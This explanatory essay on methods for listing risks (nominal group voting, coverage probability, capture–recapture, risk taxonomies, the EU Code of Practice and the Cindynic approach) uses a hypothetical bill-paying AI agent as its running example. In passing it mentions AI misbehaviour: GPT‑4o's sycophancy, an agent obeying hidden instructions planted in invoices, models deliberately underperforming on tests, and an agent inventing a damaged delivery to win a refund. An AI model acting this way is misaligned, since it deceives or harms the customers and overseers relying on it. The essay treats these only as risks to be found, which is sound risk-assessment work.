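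| Risk | Points from the four | Points from the three | Total | First places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 14 | 0 |
| C | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 13 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins with 14 points, although nobody put it first. A comes third, although four of the seven people thought it was the most important risk. If the facilitator had counted only first places, A would have won.

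Both results are valid. Adding up points favours a risk that everybody worries about to some extent, while counting first places favours the main worry of the largest faction. The order also depends on the arbitrary number of points given to each rank. If a first choice were worth 4 points instead of 3, A and C would tie on 16 and B would drop to third with 14. C would also have beaten B, by 14 to 13, if just one of the four people had swapped their second and third choices. The company can reasonably conclude that A, B and C all need early attention, but it shouldn't give any weight to their order.

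The more serious problem is E. Only the security specialist understands how an attacker could tamper with the update. The specialist thinks tampering is unlikely and leaves it off the ballot, which has room for only three risks. The other six don't know enough about it to vote for it. E therefore scores nothing, the same as an entry that the whole group considers silly.

A more forceful specialist wouldn't have changed the result much. If one of the three people who ranked C, B, D had put E first instead, E would have received 3 of the 42 points the group hands out. The total mostly reflects how many people share a worry. That is useful for choosing a party venue, but only one person may know about a rare accident, and the votes of six people who know nothing about it easily outweigh that person's.

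Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose double payments happen a thousand times a year and cost $40 each, or $40,000 in total. Suppose the attack on the update has a one in a thousand chance in any year and would cost $200 million. Its average cost is $200,000 a year, five times that of the double payments, and a single attack might bankrupt the company. Yet the double payments (D) have 3 points and the attack (E) has none. People can't express this difference on a ballot that asks only for their top three risks, because they can't rate how likely a risk is separately from how bad it would be.

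Long lists make the problem worse. If seven people choose three entries each from a list of 40, at most 21 entries can receive points, so at least 19 will score zero whatever their merits.

A vote is still a sensible way to set priorities, because the company can't analyse 40 risks on the same day and the people who will do the work should have a say in where it starts. But the score should decide only the order in which the risks are analysed. The facilitator copies every idea into the company's list of risks, whatever its score, and an entry leaves the list only when someone has analysed it and written down why it doesn't matter.

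That rule alone might leave E at the bottom of the queue for a year, but two additions could help. First, each person could send one entry straight to analysis, regardless of the vote, if they write a sentence explaining why. With seven people, this adds at most seven entries. Second, people could score severity separately from likelihood, and the group could analyse early anything that even one person rates as catastrophic. *Characterization of Strategies to Enhance the Provision of Holistic Services*, a study of community organisations in Washington State, shows that NGT can work with two scores, as its participants rated ideas separately for feasibility and impact.

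These rules would also have helped the few OpenAI testers who felt that GPT‑4o was slightly off. They would probably have lost a vote against colleagues who could point to good test results.

Koessler and Schuett consider NGT most useful for making decisions, and the vote serves that purpose. But the group has already produced its list of risks before it votes, so a team that only wants the list can skip the vote.

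### The 1974 comparison and what came after

In a 1974 article, Van de Ven and Delbecq compared NGT with Delphi and with ordinary discussion. They asked 60 groups of seven people, 20 groups for each method, to write a job description for student counsellors living in university dormitories. This task has no correct answer, so the researchers measured how many different ideas each group produced and how satisfied its members were.

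The NGT and Delphi groups produced significantly more ideas than the discussion groups. NGT produced slightly more than Delphi, but the difference wasn't significant. NGT participants were the most satisfied.

The study had an impressive number of groups, whereas many brainstorming experiments had only a few for each condition. The result also fits what other researchers have found about talking and waiting. But its authors had invented one of the three methods. They compared NGT with ordinary discussion, so their result isn't direct evidence for the international standard's statement that NGT produces more ideas than brainstorming. They also had no condition in which people wrote lists alone and never met, so the study can't show how much of the advantage came from the silent writing and how much from the rest of the procedure. And a job description draws on everyday knowledge, whereas only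 one specialist may be able to foresee a rare accident.

Later findings on satisfaction are mixed. Burton's review cites four studies that found people more satisfied with NGT, one that found no difference and one that found people more satisfied with ordinary discussion. All four favourable studies came from Van de Ven and Delbecq or Burton and colleagues, so they offer weaker support than four independent studies would. Burton also reports evidence that discussion groups were better at combining and evaluating information and at reaching agreement, while NGT was better at producing ideas and setting priorities.

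In this literature, "nominal group" can mean either a group using the nominal group technique or a set of individuals who work separately and have their ideas pooled. Burton's evidence for the strengths of nominal groups includes a 1970 experiment by Bouchard and Hare, which compared talking groups with pooled individuals. The experiment supports writing ideas down separately, but it can't show that reading them out in turn, clarifying them or voting adds anything.

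Stephenson tested the technique outside the laboratory in July 1977, when 50 people from government, universities and industry spent a day using NGT to contribute to a solar energy plan for Oklahoma. Afterwards they rated the workshop on the quality and number of ideas, efficiency, equal participation and other points. Their ratings were significantly above neutral on everything except how NGT compared with Delphi. But Stephenson had no comparison workshop, and assumed that an ordinary discussion would have received neutral ratings. People often enjoy a well-organised day, so this is weak evidence that NGT caused the high scores.

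The experiments give good reason to expect NGT to produce a longer list than an ordinary meeting does. They didn't test whether a longer list includes more of the serious risks.

### Uses in health care and AI

Health researchers use NGT widely, often to set research priorities or agree on what to measure. *Methodological reflections to support good practice in using nominal group techniques* draws on sixteen papers from palliative care alone. Published uses of NGT for AI risks seem much rarer, and the closest examples leave out part of the procedure.

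*Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) describes how Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Sweden listed the risks as it prepared to let AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. Three radiologists met in one session and three radiographers, who take the images, in another. The moderators asked questions such as "What could go wrong if AI replaced the radiologist?" and made sure that each session covered eight areas, including patient safety, finance, law and technology. Participants first wrote down their thoughts, to avoid influencing one another, and then shared and discussed their notes. The moderators also spoke separately to four other staff members, including an IT manager and a financial controller, and to two outside experts.

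The researchers call the two group sessions collaborative ideation, or brainstorming, but the sessions were the first half of an NGT meeting, without the vote. Together with the interviews, they produced 87 risks, which the researchers cut to 23 by removing duplicates, refining entries and reviewing their relevance. A further discussion produced 51 actions to reduce these risks.

Testing the software would probably not have revealed some of the risks. Radiographers write notes about symptoms that patients mention, and both the radiologists and the radiographers worried that a single radiologist might overlook these notes. The hospital responded by having radiographers flag those cases in the image system, which puts them on a special list. Other risks included the pressure on a radiologist who knows that nobody else will catch the AI's mistakes, and the possibility that junior radiologists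 would never acquire the skills of their seniors.

Separating the two professions may have made the radiographers more willing to speak, but it also prevented them from combining their knowledge with the radiologists' during the session. Many of the 64 items removed in the reduction from 87 to 23 were presumably duplicates, but the researchers may have removed some because they thought them irrelevant. A hospital would want to keep those on file with the reason for removing them.

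Rose, Shearer and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying High-Priority Ethical Challenges for Precision Emergency Medicine*, followed the procedure more closely, though on a related subject. Precision medicine uses large amounts of genetic, medical and lifestyle data to tailor treatment to each patient. Twelve emergency physicians familiar with precision medicine met at a conference in Boston in 2021 and listed ethical problems with using it in emergency departments.

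They wrote silently for ten minutes and listed 82 problems, about seven each. Reading them out took only another ten minutes because each person read a whole list in one turn. Clarifying and merging the problems took half an hour and left 48. Several of these would apply to almost any medical AI, such as whether flawed data will lead to flawed recommendations, whether somebody could identify patients from anonymised records, and what happens if a recommendation is wrong.

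The physicians were then supposed to rank the problems, but they declined because they felt the problems were connected and about equally important. Instead, they spent forty minutes sorting them into a grid, with values, privacy and justice on one side and the stages of collecting data, using it and dealing with the after-effects on the other. As a result, no problem was dropped for getting too few votes, but a hospital that can work on only five of the 48 gets little help in choosing them.

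Some physicians may also have left out strange or unlikely problems because the researchers had asked for "high priority" concerns. A company that wants a complete list should ask for anything that could go wrong and leave priorities for the vote.

Other recent projects have used NGT on AI for related purposes. *Cyber-Creativity* reports that 31 members of a creativity society's task force on AI agreed on ten research challenges in online meetings inspired by NGT. *Nurses’ Perspectives on Evidence Dissemination Barriers and Large Language Model–Based Support* describes a version run through questionnaires and social media, so the nurses never had to meet at the same time. *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* describes how researchers used a modified version to decide how to improve a chatbot for parents. They chose it over Delphi because they wanted a structured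 discussion and didn't need anonymity.

The number of participants may be another reason to choose Delphi. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts in 37 countries. If each expert had spent half a minute reading out one idea, the first round would have taken more than two hours.

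## How much of the risk a group's list covers

Suppose the company with the bill-paying agent lists 40 risks in its NGT session. The list would be the same whether the agent had 45 risks or 400. A group may stop because it has found every risk, but groups that talk while generating ideas also run out of them early. The members' feeling that they have been thorough shows only that none of them can think of another risk.

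The company can still use simple probability to work out how much each extra person is likely to add to its list. It can also compare two lists that people made separately to get a rough estimate of how many risks are on neither.

### What each extra person adds

Take a single risk, and suppose each person has a probability p of writing it down. Each person then misses it with probability 1 − p. If n people write their lists independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them names it is therefore:

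1 − (1 − p)^n

If one person in ten would think of the risk, the chance that all seven people in the session miss it is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so they find it 52% of the time. It takes 22 people to raise that to about 90%.

| Chance that one person names the risk | Chance that 7 people find it | Chance that 22 people find it | People needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% | 4 |
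| 10% | 52% | 90% | 22 |
| 1% | 7% | 20% | 230 |

A real system has risks of all these kinds. Suppose the agent has 100 risks: 20 that half of all people would name, 40 that one in ten would name and 40 that one in a hundred would name. On average, seven people would list 43 of them, and 22 people would list 64. Of the 36 that the larger group would miss, 32 are risks that only one in a hundred people would name. Those aren't necessarily the least serious, and the attack on the agent's software update could be one of them.

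The formula assumes that people think independently. If the seven talk first, and in effect become only three independent sources, their chance of finding a risk that each person has a one-in-ten chance of finding falls from 52% to 27%.

### Blind spots that a whole group shares

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same chance of naming a risk, but for some people the chance is zero. Fifty bookkeepers who have never heard of attacks on software updates won't list them as a risk. If each security specialist has a 50% chance of listing this risk, adding one to the group raises its chance from zero to 50%, and adding a second raises it to 75%.

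If everyone in a group has the same blind spot, adding more people like them won't uncover the risks they all miss. Suppose the kind of people the company invites cannot see 30% of the agent's risks, and each person has a one-in-ten chance of naming each of the others. On average, seven people would cover 37% of the risks and 22 people would cover 63%. A thousand would cover 70%, which is the most that any number of such people could cover.

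Economists may have had a blind spot of this sort before the financial crisis of 2008. Derbyshire (2026) recalls in *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* that Queen Elizabeth II asked professors at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed it coming. Two professors later blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". The economist Steve Keen did anticipate the crisis, and attributes much of it to private debt, which Keen says conventional macroeconomics largely ignores. One correct warning doesn't prove that Keen's approach is better, since someone is usually predicting a crash. But if Keen is right, consulting more conventional macroeconomists would not have added private debt to the list.

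### Estimating the risks that two teams missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture, and a company can use it with two lists of risks.

Suppose one team lists 40 risks, another lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 risks, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the risks, its 40 entries are 40% of a total of 100. In general, the estimate is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number they share:

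40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different risks, so about 42 are on neither.

The estimate depends on how strictly the facilitator matches entries. If the facilitator counts "fake invoices" and "bills for goods nobody ordered" as the same risk, and makes two more equally loose matches, the lists share 15 entries and the estimate falls to 80. A stricter facilitator who finds 10 matches gets 120.

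The estimate is too low when the teams think alike. Suppose the agent has 200 risks, but both teams can see only the same 100. They could easily produce the lists above, with 40 and 30 entries and 12 in common. The formula would still give 100, because neither list contains any of the other 100 risks, and the company would think it had missed 42 risks when it had missed 142.

Even when teams have different backgrounds, their lists overlap too much if some risks are easier for everyone to think of. Suppose there are 100 risks, half easy and half hard, and two teams each find 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team lists 35 risks, and on average they share 18 or 19, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 66, a third below the actual 100, even though neither team influenced the other.

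The estimate can also be too high. If one team covers security and the other covers accounting, their lists may share only four entries, which raises the estimate to 300. Giving both teams the same question and scope avoids this problem, and the company can then treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

### Two workshops on the same clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, used capture–recapture on a service in community clinics in north London, where pharmacists looked after patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patients needed regular blood tests, and the pharmacists adjusted their doses.

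The researchers held two workshops on the service on the same day, with the same facilitators but different participants. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group used SWIFT, the "what if?" method. The other used healthcare failure mode and effects analysis (HFMEA), in which a team lists the ways each step of a process could fail and rates how likely and how severe each failure would be. Two of the researchers then compared the groups' lists.

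| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks on the list | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of full matches differ because one broad entry sometimes matched two narrower ones. In both cases, more than half the entries had no match at all.

The lists differed on some serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including recording the wrong dose and giving a patient the wrong documents.

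Potts and colleagues estimated that the service had a total of 190 risks, counting each partial match as half a match. Together, the two lists contained roughly 110 different risks, which would leave about 80 that neither group found.

The true total was probably higher, because both groups worked through the same diagram of the service, which showed only the steps the service directly controlled. Earlier investigations and staff interviews had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for example through poor communication with their family doctors. Both lists largely omitted these risks. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics took blood. The HFMEA group brought up whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the format. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought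 their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

With only one group for each technique, the study can't show whether the lists differed because of the methods, the people or the extra four hours. The people probably account for some of the difference. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups applied the same technique to the same process and found few risks in common. The two researchers who compared the lists also agreed only moderately at first on which entries matched, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion. But even if they had counted every partial match as a full one, most entries would still have had no counterpart.

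The length of a list doesn't show how much of the risk it covers either. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 hazard analyses. Studies that applied the most common technique to a patient's ordinary course of treatment listed between 11 and 216 hazards. In one study of a more specialised treatment, three sites listed 135, 104 and 146 hazards. The count alone doesn't show whether the site with 146 had more hazards, searched harder or split the same hazards into smaller pieces.

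### Why reviewers don't notice the gaps

The company could ask outsiders to read its finished list and point out what is missing, but an experiment from 1978 suggests that they may not notice very much. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), showed college students a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The students estimated how many out of every 100 failures belonged on each branch.

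Some students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition system and mischief. Students with the full tree put 39% of failures on those three branches and 8% under "other", so students with the shorter tree should have put about 47% under "other". They put only 14% there, although their instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. They assigned much of the rest to the branches they could see. The battery, for example, got 43%, compared with 26% from students with the full tree.

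Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did only somewhat better. Those with the shorter tree put 22% under "other", whereas the answers of mechanics with the full tree implied it should be 44%. The first group knew that cars have ignition systems, but that knowledge had too little effect on their answers. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

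The participants were dividing up percentages, and they might have given better answers if asked directly what was missing. But risk reviewers often do something similar when they judge whether a list is good enough to approve a launch. Adding an "other" row is unlikely to make them allow enough for the risks the list leaves out.

A company can get more from its reviewers by having them write their own lists of risks before they see its draft list. A mechanic starting with a blank sheet, for example, would presumably have mentioned the ignition. The company can then compare the two lists and use the overlap to estimate how many risks both have missed.

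### What published AI frameworks cover

Published catalogues of AI risks also have gaps. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm. The large survey of experts mentioned earlier used these categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* introduces the online database, which covers the same 74 frameworks.

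*The AI Risk Repository* (2024), an earlier edition that Slattery and colleagues updated in 2025 to include 65 frameworks, counts how many of 24 risk categories each framework mentioned. The average was 8, with a range from 1 to 19. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the frameworks, but the category covering overreliance on AI and its unsafe use appeared in only 32%. GPT‑4o's sycophancy would fit most naturally in that category, so a company that picked one framework at random would have had about a one in three chance of finding a heading for it.

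Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, are rarer still. Only 7% of frameworks in the 2026 edition mentioned them. The coverage formula also applies to frameworks in place of people. A company that chose three frameworks at random would have about a 20% chance of finding multi-agent risks in at least one of them.

Many of the frameworks deal with one kind of AI and may never have been intended to cover everything, so these figures don't mean that they are bad. However, a framework that mentions a category doesn't necessarily cover the risks within it. A team that sees the heading "fraud" may think of fake invoices without realizing that their agent can read a hidden instruction in one.

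Slattery and colleagues also asked experts to recommend frameworks missing from the repository. Between May 2024 and March 2025, experts recommended 44 documents, and 22 qualified. From then until December 2025, they recommended 78, and only 9 qualified. The falling yield suggests that the repository now has most of the published frameworks that meet its criteria. It is not evidence about risks that nobody has published, because the researchers took their categories from the same literature.

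### What developers look for

Ziosi and colleagues found that many AI developers' safety frameworks focus on a model's capabilities (what it can do, such as help make biological weapons or automate AI research). Some also consider its propensities (what it tends to do, such as deliberately perform badly on tests). Developers pay less systematic attention to affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do) and to the setting in which people use it.

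For example, the same model might read invoices in a chat window or inside the bill-paying agent. Its capabilities and propensities could be identical in both, but only the agent has access to a bank account. A company that examined only the model would miss much of the danger.

Ziosi and colleagues also point to blind spots where one firm's product connects to another's, because companies have no standard way to list these dependencies or agree on who is responsible for each connection. The warfarin clinics had the same problem where patients moved between services. Slovic and colleagues describe an older case at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems. Engineers had designed such systems to be independent, but the control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. A team that examined each cooling system separately could easily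 have missed the danger from the shared cable route.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a starting list of risks. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). That chapter is for providers of the most advanced models.

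A provider that signs the Code must identify its model's systemic risks, which are roughly those that could harm society on a large scale. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the provider has to list risks based on the types in an appendix. These types cover public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, with examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The provider then assesses the listed risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the provider must complete the whole process before major decisions, such as releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an existing one.

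This is better than letting companies start wherever they like. A regulator can check whether a provider considered every type in the appendix and can ask why a type produced no entries. But it is much harder to check whether the provider found the important risks within each type. A company planning an update like the one that made GPT‑4o sycophantic could consider "public health" conscientiously and still think only of pandemics and bad medical advice.

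Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognise, in the chapter's preamble, that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A brainstorm or an NGT session can't do that, because its list may be incomplete.

The chapter applies to model providers, not to AI systems. If the company with the bill-paying agent built it on another firm's model, the company would therefore have no duties under the chapter, even though many of the agent's risks come from what the company added.

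### Using a taxonomy without stopping at its edges

A taxonomy, or organised set of risk categories, can make a group's list much broader. If the team reaches "multi-agent risks" while going through the repository's 24 categories, someone may realise that two customers' agents could keep sending each other reminders and late fees all weekend. Koessler and Schuett recommend using taxonomies, partly to reduce such blind spots.

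The repository also has a second taxonomy, which sorts risks by whether a person or an AI causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they occur before or after release. Combining the two taxonomies gives less obvious prompts. For example, people usually think of fraud as something a criminal does on purpose, so the prompt "fraud that the agent commits by accident, after release" might lead the team to add a new entry, such as the agent inventing a damaged delivery to get a customer a refund.

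But Koessler and Schuett also warned, as Ziosi and colleagues note, that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness. The list looks finished once every category has an entry. People may also drop a concern that fits no category, as the HFMEA group did with patients' understanding. Slattery and colleagues changed their categories when they found risks that didn't fit, but a team with an hour to complete a form has little reason to do the same.

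Potts and colleagues recommend "fuzzy boundaries", where the team records out-of-scope issues instead of rejecting them, and regularly reviews whether the scope should change. For the agent, the team might keep a page headed "not our system" for worries about the bank, the email provider and the suppliers' own software. If that page fills up quickly, the company has probably drawn its boundary in the wrong place. Ziosi and colleagues add that the list of risks should include the scope, assumptions and method behind it, so that later readers can see which areas nobody examined.

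Derbyshire suggests using a theory of how designers invent products to go beyond known risks without simply making things up. The team picks something that is true of every known case, imagines a case where it isn't, and investigates whether that case is possible. For example, known fake invoices might all have been written to fool a person. The team could then ask whether someone could write one that fools only the agent and that any person would recognise as nonsense. The engineer can test this in an afternoon, then either add the risk to the list or rule it out. Derbyshire illustrates the method with the 2008 crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it is much easier to pick the right assumption to question after the disaster has happened.

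The order of the steps also affects the estimate of missing risks. If two teams work through the same taxonomy, both will tend to list the risks it suggests. Their lists will overlap more, which lowers the capture–recapture estimate even if the teams are no closer to finding the risks the taxonomy omits. The company should therefore have both teams write their lists, and compare those lists to make the estimate, before it hands out the taxonomy.

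## The Cindynic approach: looking for danger in goals, values, rules, data and models

An analyst using the Cindynic approach asks people about their work and looks for gaps in their answers, whereas brainstorming and NGT start by asking what could go wrong.

Analysts can find a danger by comparing interview answers, so the people they interview don't have to imagine an accident. At the company with the bill-paying agent, a product manager might explain that the agent should pay every invoice within an hour, day or night, and mention later that a member of staff has to check every payment over $1,000. The checkers go home at six. The manager may never have connected these facts, but an analyst can see that a large invoice will eventually arrive after six, and somebody will have to break either the one-hour deadline or the rule about checking.

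### From Bhopal to a science of danger

In *Cindynic concepts*, Planchette (2014) traces the Cindynic approach to the lessons of three disasters and of more ordinary dangers such as road accidents. In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl.

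Georges-Yves Kervern, a French mining engineer who had moved into finance and insurance, led the early work. In December 1987, an association of executives he chaired helped organise a conference on major risks at UNESCO in Paris. It drew 1,475 people from 13 countries, according to ISTE's *Cindyniques, la science du danger* (2022), a book by a group of French risk specialists. The new field took its name, "cindyniques", from the Greek word for danger.

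Kervern and a team of researchers compared industrial, natural and domestic accidents and concluded that faulty equipment and operators' mistakes didn't fully explain them. They argued that, just as a germ does more harm in a body with a weak immune system, an accident is more likely in an organisation where gaps and ambiguities have built up without any suitable defence. They called these weaknesses deficits, after immune deficiency.

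The central claim of cindynics is that disasters grow out of gaps in what organisations know, want and permit. The Bhopal gas leak is an example. O'Reilly's *Examples of Approaches* describes how people looking for work settled right up to the factory gates, without any urban plan, while the population of greater Bhopal rose from 225,000 to about 700,000. When the plant began to lose money in the early 1980s, its managers cut the workforce and replaced trained staff with less competent ones. These problems were already present when the gas escaped during maintenance, and inspecting the valves would not have revealed them.

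Kervern (2005), in *Emergence et histoire des cindyniques*, adds that people resist seeing danger. For example, Kervern says the Titanic sank because those in charge believed it was unsinkable. Officials issue reassuring statements before a disaster and ignore the people who predict trouble, and newspapers then report that anyone could have foreseen it.

ISTE's contributors also point to a graph of fatal accidents in scheduled air travel. The rate fell from 1987 until about 2003 and then levelled off, and they suggest that organisational problems stop it falling further. The graph is weak support for this because it covers only one industry, and a level rate doesn't show what caused the remaining accidents.

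### The five criteria

The analyst sorts what people say under five headings, which IEC (2019) calls goals, values, rules, data and models. Kervern uses similar names, but with "memory" instead of "data".

| Criterion | Kervern's name | What the analyst wants to know | Possible answer about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Finalités (aims) | What is this team or organisation for? | "Customers should never have to think about an invoice again." |
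| Values | Valeurs | What do these people care about most? | "We don't keep customers waiting." |
| Rules | Règles | What must they do, and what may they do? | "Someone checks every payment over $1,000." |
| Data | Mémoire (memory) | Which facts and records do they use? | "We read the complaints every Monday." |
| Models | Modèles | How do they think things work? | "The agent treats an email as information, never as an order." |

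A "model" here is any idea of how something works that people rely on when they decide what to do, whether a set of equations or a hunch about customers. The term doesn't refer to AI models. The answer in the last row is a model in this sense, but it is wrong because an email can contain a hidden instruction that the agent obeys.

"Memory" may be a better word than "data", because an organisation can own a record that nobody there remembers. O'Reilly's *The Usefulness of Cindynics Tools* asks under this heading, "What do the actors know?", and a spreadsheet of wrong payments on a former employee's laptop would add little to what they know.

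### The hyperspace of danger

Kervern treated the five criteria as the axes of a "hyperspace of danger". Some writers give the axes more technical names. *Risk Profiling from the European Statistics on Accidents at Work* (Lombardi, Fargnoli and Parise, 2019), for example, calls the combination of data and models the "epistemic-mnesic space", meaning the space of knowledge and memory. It pairs rules with values in an "ethical-axiological space" and puts goals on a "teleological" plane between the two spaces.

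In practice, the hyperspace of danger is a checklist with five headings, which the diagram illustrates. In mathematics, a point in a five-dimensional space is a list of five numbers, and one can calculate the distance between two points. The hyperspace of danger has no such points or distances, because values and rules have no numerical scale.

Kervern did have a more mathematical idea, which was to treat danger as a propensity. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper and means the tendency of a situation to produce a certain outcome, as a loaded die tends to land on six. For Kervern, the propensity to disaster is a function of the situation, with deficits and dissonances as its inputs. One could write this as:

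danger = f(deficits, dissonances)

But Kervern's history doesn't give a formula for f, so for now the equation only expresses the belief that more deficits mean more danger. Nobody can use it to calculate whether six deficits are twice as dangerous as three, or whether having no crisis plan is worse than having vague goals. To estimate f, researchers would need to record the deficits of many organisations and then count their accidents.

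Cindynics also has seven axioms. Guarnieri, of the École des Mines de Paris, conceded in 2003 that they lack the virtues of mathematical axioms but thought that everyone in the field interpreted them clearly and in the same way. This is doubtful, because his version of the fourth axiom makes a different claim from Kervern's, though both may be true. In Kervern's version, people's perceptions of danger are subject to ambiguities about data, models, aims, rules and values. In Guarnieri's, it is hard to separate a situation clearly into those five dimensions.

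Some of the axioms are still useful as advice. One is that the amount of danger people see depends on their position and on where the analyst draws the boundaries of the study. Another is that people's aims naturally conflict, so an organisation has to state and rank them. A third is that every intervention both reduces danger and creates it.

### From interviews to a table

At the company with the agent, the analyst would first set the study's limits in time, space and membership. The study might run from three months before launch to a year after, cover customers in Germany and the United States, and include the product team, the engineers, customer support, the bank, the supplier of the underlying AI model and the customers.

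These limits largely determine what the study can find. An analyst who leaves out the bank could miss dangers at the boundary, as the two teams at the London warfarin clinics did. ISTE's group found that choosing the stakeholders was one of the method's difficulties.

The analyst then prepares open questions for semi-structured interviews, but can follow up on whatever the person brings up. IEC notes that the answers can be confidential and that other group members don't bias them, so they are more independent than in a meeting. It also notes that interviews don't trigger imagination as groups do, and that nobody challenges a biased answer. Bias matters less here than in most interviews, because the analyst wants to know what people believe as well as what is true. For example, if the engineers wrongly think that the bank checks every payment, that belief is a finding.

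The analyst then enters each stakeholder's deficits in a table. These invented entries follow the types that IEC gives as examples:

| Stakeholder | Goals | Values | Rules | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Paying within an hour conflicts with the rule on checking | Speed and safety both matter, in no set order | Two rules on keeping emails conflict, and neither has priority | Nobody has read fraud reports from other countries | Nobody has considered hidden instructions |
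| Engineers | Fewer confirmations would breach the security standard | They focus on test scores | They don't refer to the procedure for changing payment limits | Nobody records near misses | They have three ways to estimate fraud and no preferred one |
| Customer support | No deficit found | They focus on keeping customers happy | They have no procedure for a suspected theft | Nobody counts wrong payments separately | They can't explain the agent's mistakes |

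The conflict between the product team's goal and the checking rule is dangerous because people have to resolve it by themselves, often under pressure. A checker who arrives at nine to find 300 late payments waiting may approve them without reading them. The company would still have the rule, but it wouldn't work as a safeguard.

Unranked values lead to a similar problem. Everyone at a company may agree that speed and safety both matter, and find out that they disagree about which comes first only when a test fails the night before launch. If the company hasn't already settled this, whoever happens to be working that night will decide.

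Ignored experience from other countries is the easiest of these to correct. If criminals in the Netherlands have already learned to send fake invoices to rival agents, the product team could find out in an afternoon. Kervern discusses harder cases, where scientists can't determine what the danger is, such as mad cow disease, whose causes were largely unexplained when governments had to act. An analyst should mark these cases separately, since training the engineers won't help if nobody knows the answer.

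Sorting the answers takes judgement. "We always release on Fridays" could be a rule, a value or just a habit. When ISTE's group sent its members a questionnaire, four of the ten who replied said it was hard to interpret information and sort it under the five headings.

The analyst also needs something to compare the answers with. Kervern defines a deficit as the difference between what an observer sees and what the observer would like to see, which could be an ideal or a benchmark. An analyst who has never heard of hidden instructions won't notice that the product team hasn't considered them. So the empty cell in the support team's row means only that this analyst found nothing there.

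### Coming back six months later

The analyst repeats the interviews at later dates and compares the tables because, as O'Reilly's *The Usefulness of the Cindynics Approach and Method* explains, every situation changes and may drift towards a bad outcome without anyone realising.

Suppose that in March, customers have to confirm any payment over $50. By September, the product team has raised the limit to $500 because customers complained about the interruptions. The engineers designed their fraud checks around the lower limit, and nobody has told them about the change. Neither team has been obviously reckless. The AI model has not changed, so testing it again would show nothing new, but a second round of interviews could reveal that the engineers are still relying on the $50 limit.

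This is an advantage over a single brainstorm, which records what people thought in one session, but only if the analyst goes back often enough. For example, an interview in September is too late if the fraud starts in June.

The final step is a programme for reducing the deficits. IEC recommends that the team include people with practical experience of the work and those who will carry out the changes. The axiom about interventions applies here. For example, making customers confirm every payment closes one gap, but customers who see twenty requests a day will probably start to press "yes" automatically.

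### No ranking, and a lot of interviews

IEC acknowledges that the approach doesn't try to prioritise risks or their sources. The table above lists 14 deficits but doesn't show whether the company should deal first with the out-of-hours payments or the missing record of near misses. In the preface to ISTE's book, André Lannoy, vice-president of the French Institute for Risk Management, similarly warns that without figures for likelihood or severity, a manager may spend too much on some dangers and leave others without enough protection.

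A company could partly solve this by asking what accidents each deficit might lead to. For example, the deficit "nobody has considered hidden instructions" could become the risk "a stranger emails the agent an instruction and empties the customer's account". That entry has a source, an event and a consequence, so the company can add it to its ordinary list of risks and analyse it there. This adds work, and it requires imagination that the interviews don't supply.

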